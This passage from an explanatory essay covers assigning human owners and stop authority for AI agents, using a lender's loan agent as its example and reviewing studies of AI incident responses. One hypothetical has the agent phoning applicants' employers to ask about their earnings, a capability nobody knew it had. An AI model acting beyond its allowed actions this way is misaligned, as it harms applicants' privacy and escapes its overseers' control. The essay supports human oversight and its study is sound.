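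The board could then mix that record with records of agents that caused no trouble and give them all to a risk officer from another firm who has not heard about the incident. If the officer cannot tell which approval led to the incident, the manager was probably no more careless than her peers. Psychologists similarly distinguish between holding people accountable for how they decided and holding them accountable only for the result, and most who study judgement are sceptical of holding people accountable only for the result.

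### Practising an assignment

The fourth premise is almost trivially true, since staff can't practise calling an incident lead if nobody has been assigned the role. An organisation can still rehearse improvisation by presenting staff with an unfamiliar failure and watching who takes charge. But if the same underwriter takes charge effectively in three exercises, the lender should write that down and give the underwriter the authority, and the role is then assigned in advance.

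Critics can fairly object that many advance assignments exist only on paper. Cruise's response plan included an incident commander, but staff reportedly abandoned the plan. Raftari warns that a person named on a form does not provide effective oversight without a view of the system, time to act and a working way to stop it.

Exercises are the best protection against assigning an owner who turns out to be unable to stop the agent. A tester calls the owner's number one evening without warning and reports a fault. The owner has to stop a copy of the agent that handles no real applications, while the tester times each step. This will reveal any disconnected number, expired password or mistaken belief that somebody else has to approve the stop.

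Such details go out of date quickly, which can make an untested assignment unusable even though nobody decided to change it. Suppose an escalation path lists three people, and each person's entry has a 2% chance per month of becoming wrong because they change jobs, phone numbers or access rights. After a year without a check, there is a 52% chance that at least one entry is wrong. If the lender tests and corrects the path every month, that chance never exceeds about 6%.

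### What happens after real incidents

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory studies of individuals who gave opinions on policies, historical events or a heart patient. None of the experiments compared an organisation that had named someone in advance with one that had not, and none measured how long a real AI incident lasted.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to real AI failures. It uses 9,705 entries from three public archives of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted the steps that companies, courts, regulators and others had reportedly taken afterwards, then sorted the responses in 6,893 entries into 32 types, with up to five types per entry.

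| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the archive |
|---|---|
| Legal action, or action by courts, police or regulators | 34% to 45% |
| An investigation of the incident | 30% to 43% |
| Restricting, suspending or withdrawing the system | 20% to 25% |
| Compensation, or other financial and market measures | 13% to 16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3% to 4% |

Investigation was the most common single type of the 32, since the legal row combines two types. Investigations were reported more often than restrictions on the system. Journalists cover lawsuits and public statements more than internal repairs, so this doesn't show that most faulty systems kept running. A company that quietly changed its on-call rota, for example, would rarely appear in the data. Denial is probably undercounted too, because an organisation that stays silent seldom gives journalists a story.

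The study cannot show whether assignments made before an incident work better than those made after, because Popchanovska and colleagues excluded measures taken beforehand and did not check whether any response was effective. They also gave a shutdown the same label whether the company was following a plan or improvising. Some incidents appear in more than one archive.

A more useful archive would record when the organisation gave a named person authority to stop the system, when staff detected the fault and when the harm ended. Even then, companies that assign this authority early may also have better monitoring and more staff, which could explain why they end the harm sooner.

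A controlled exercise could separate these explanations. Raftari has proposed one to test the hypothesis that stop thresholds fixed in advance shorten containment, but it has no results yet. The teams with fixed thresholds would also have a central incident command, so faster containment would not show which change had helped. Using four groups, with thresholds alone, central command alone, both, or neither, would help distinguish the two effects.

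Raftari would run the exercises on a simulated company network with no route to real systems. The main measures, set in advance, would include the time taken to contain a failure, and needless stops would be a secondary measure. Evidence that ordinary controls do equally well at lower cost would count against Raftari's more complex scheme. The same exercise could directly test whether the timing of an assignment matters. Half of the teams would learn a week beforehand who could order a stop, and the other half would have to work it out after the failure began.

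### Incidents that nobody foresaw

No list of owners and triggers can cover every failure. Suppose the lender's agent starts phoning applicants' employers to ask what the applicants earn. Nobody knew that it could make calls, so no rule mentions them, and the staff seem to have to improvise again.

The lender can prepare for this by naming someone to decide anything that no other rule covers. The incident lead on call is the obvious choice. Staff who hear about the telephone calls then know whom to contact, even though nobody predicted the problem. If people disagree about whether an existing rule applies, the incident lead decides, and a more senior person can reverse the decision later.

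Leftover authority saves time but gives its holder little chance to prepare for the particular failure. It is useful only if the holder can take actions that work against many kinds of fault, such as cancelling the agent's logins or cutting its network connection. The holder should be allowed to restrict or stop a system, but not to restart one or lift a safety limit. Where an ordinary stop could be dangerous, as with a hospital's system for ranking brain scans, the holder also needs a fallback that the staff have already tested.

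### When powerful people assign duties downwards

An advance assignment can also protect the people who make it. If Ash's directors expected trouble from the agent, they could have named a junior analyst on Thursday to have somebody to blame later. They could have guessed who would be working closest to the failure without knowing exactly what would fail, and the early date would have made the assignment look fair.

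Someone independent should approve the assignment before the agent starts work. That person should not be accountable for the agent or report to anyone who is. Raftari's proposed rule is a good checklist. It requires that, before an agent can affect outside systems, a named person or post-holder approve what it may do, know how its actions are monitored, have a practical way to stop it, and accept responsibility for investigating and repairing any harm. A junior analyst who cannot pay for weekend staff or cut off the agent would fail that check. The approver should also ask the analyst privately whether they accept the job.

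Independence is hard to achieve inside a company, where the approver and the directors may depend on the same chief executive. The UK's regime for senior managers in financial firms avoids this problem by requiring a regulator's approval, but no regulator could check the owner of every chatbot. A simpler safeguard is to record who made each assignment and any objection from the person who received it. If the record showed that the analyst asked for weekend staff and a director refused, the board would have to question the director too.

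### Needless stops

Someone who knows they will have to answer for a missed fault may stop the system too readily. Outcome bias makes this harder to judge afterwards, because a stop that turns out to be unnecessary looks foolish and a reckless decision to continue looks sensible if nothing goes wrong.

By the lender's earlier figures, stopping the agent for an hour causes 40 delays but prevents harm equal to 200 delays if the agent is faulty, so a stop is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 20%. Suppose the analyst makes four such stops, each when the chance is 25%. On average, three will be needless and one will prevent harm equal to 200 delays, which is more than the 160 delays the four stops cause together. The analyst was right to make each stop, but a board that judges each one separately by its result will count the three needless stops as mistakes.

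The board should agree the threshold in advance and judge the analyst by whether the evidence at the time met it. It can review the threshold once or twice a year, using the total cost of all stops and missed faults. Raftari similarly wants organisations to check how often a stop threshold would halt harmless work and how often it would miss a real problem.

### Better knowledge after the event

Between Thursday and Tuesday, Ash and Birch both learn that payslip layouts can change without warning and that the provider is slow to respond. They may also learn that the head of IT is better at running an incident than the head of lending. Roles assigned with this knowledge will probably be better than Ash's first attempt.

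Learning from an outcome can be reasonable rather than biased. In Fischhoff's example, someone has seen the Gurkhas win two of four indistinguishable wars. If that person hears that the Gurkhas have won a fifth, they can reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances above 50%. Similarly, the lenders should now expect more trouble from payslips. They are mistaken only if they assume that the manager should have expected it too.

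This knowledge comes too late to help with the incident that produced it, so Ash should still make assignments early and revise them as it learns more. It should put a review date on each one and let an incident lead hand over to a better-qualified colleague during an incident. It should also avoid preparing only for a repeat of the last failure. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that people who underestimate how much they have to learn may remember the past as unsurprising and then meet many surprises in the future. If Ash's directors decide that the payslip fault was obvious, they may add a check for zero salaries but leave nobody in charge of whatever the agent gets wrong next.
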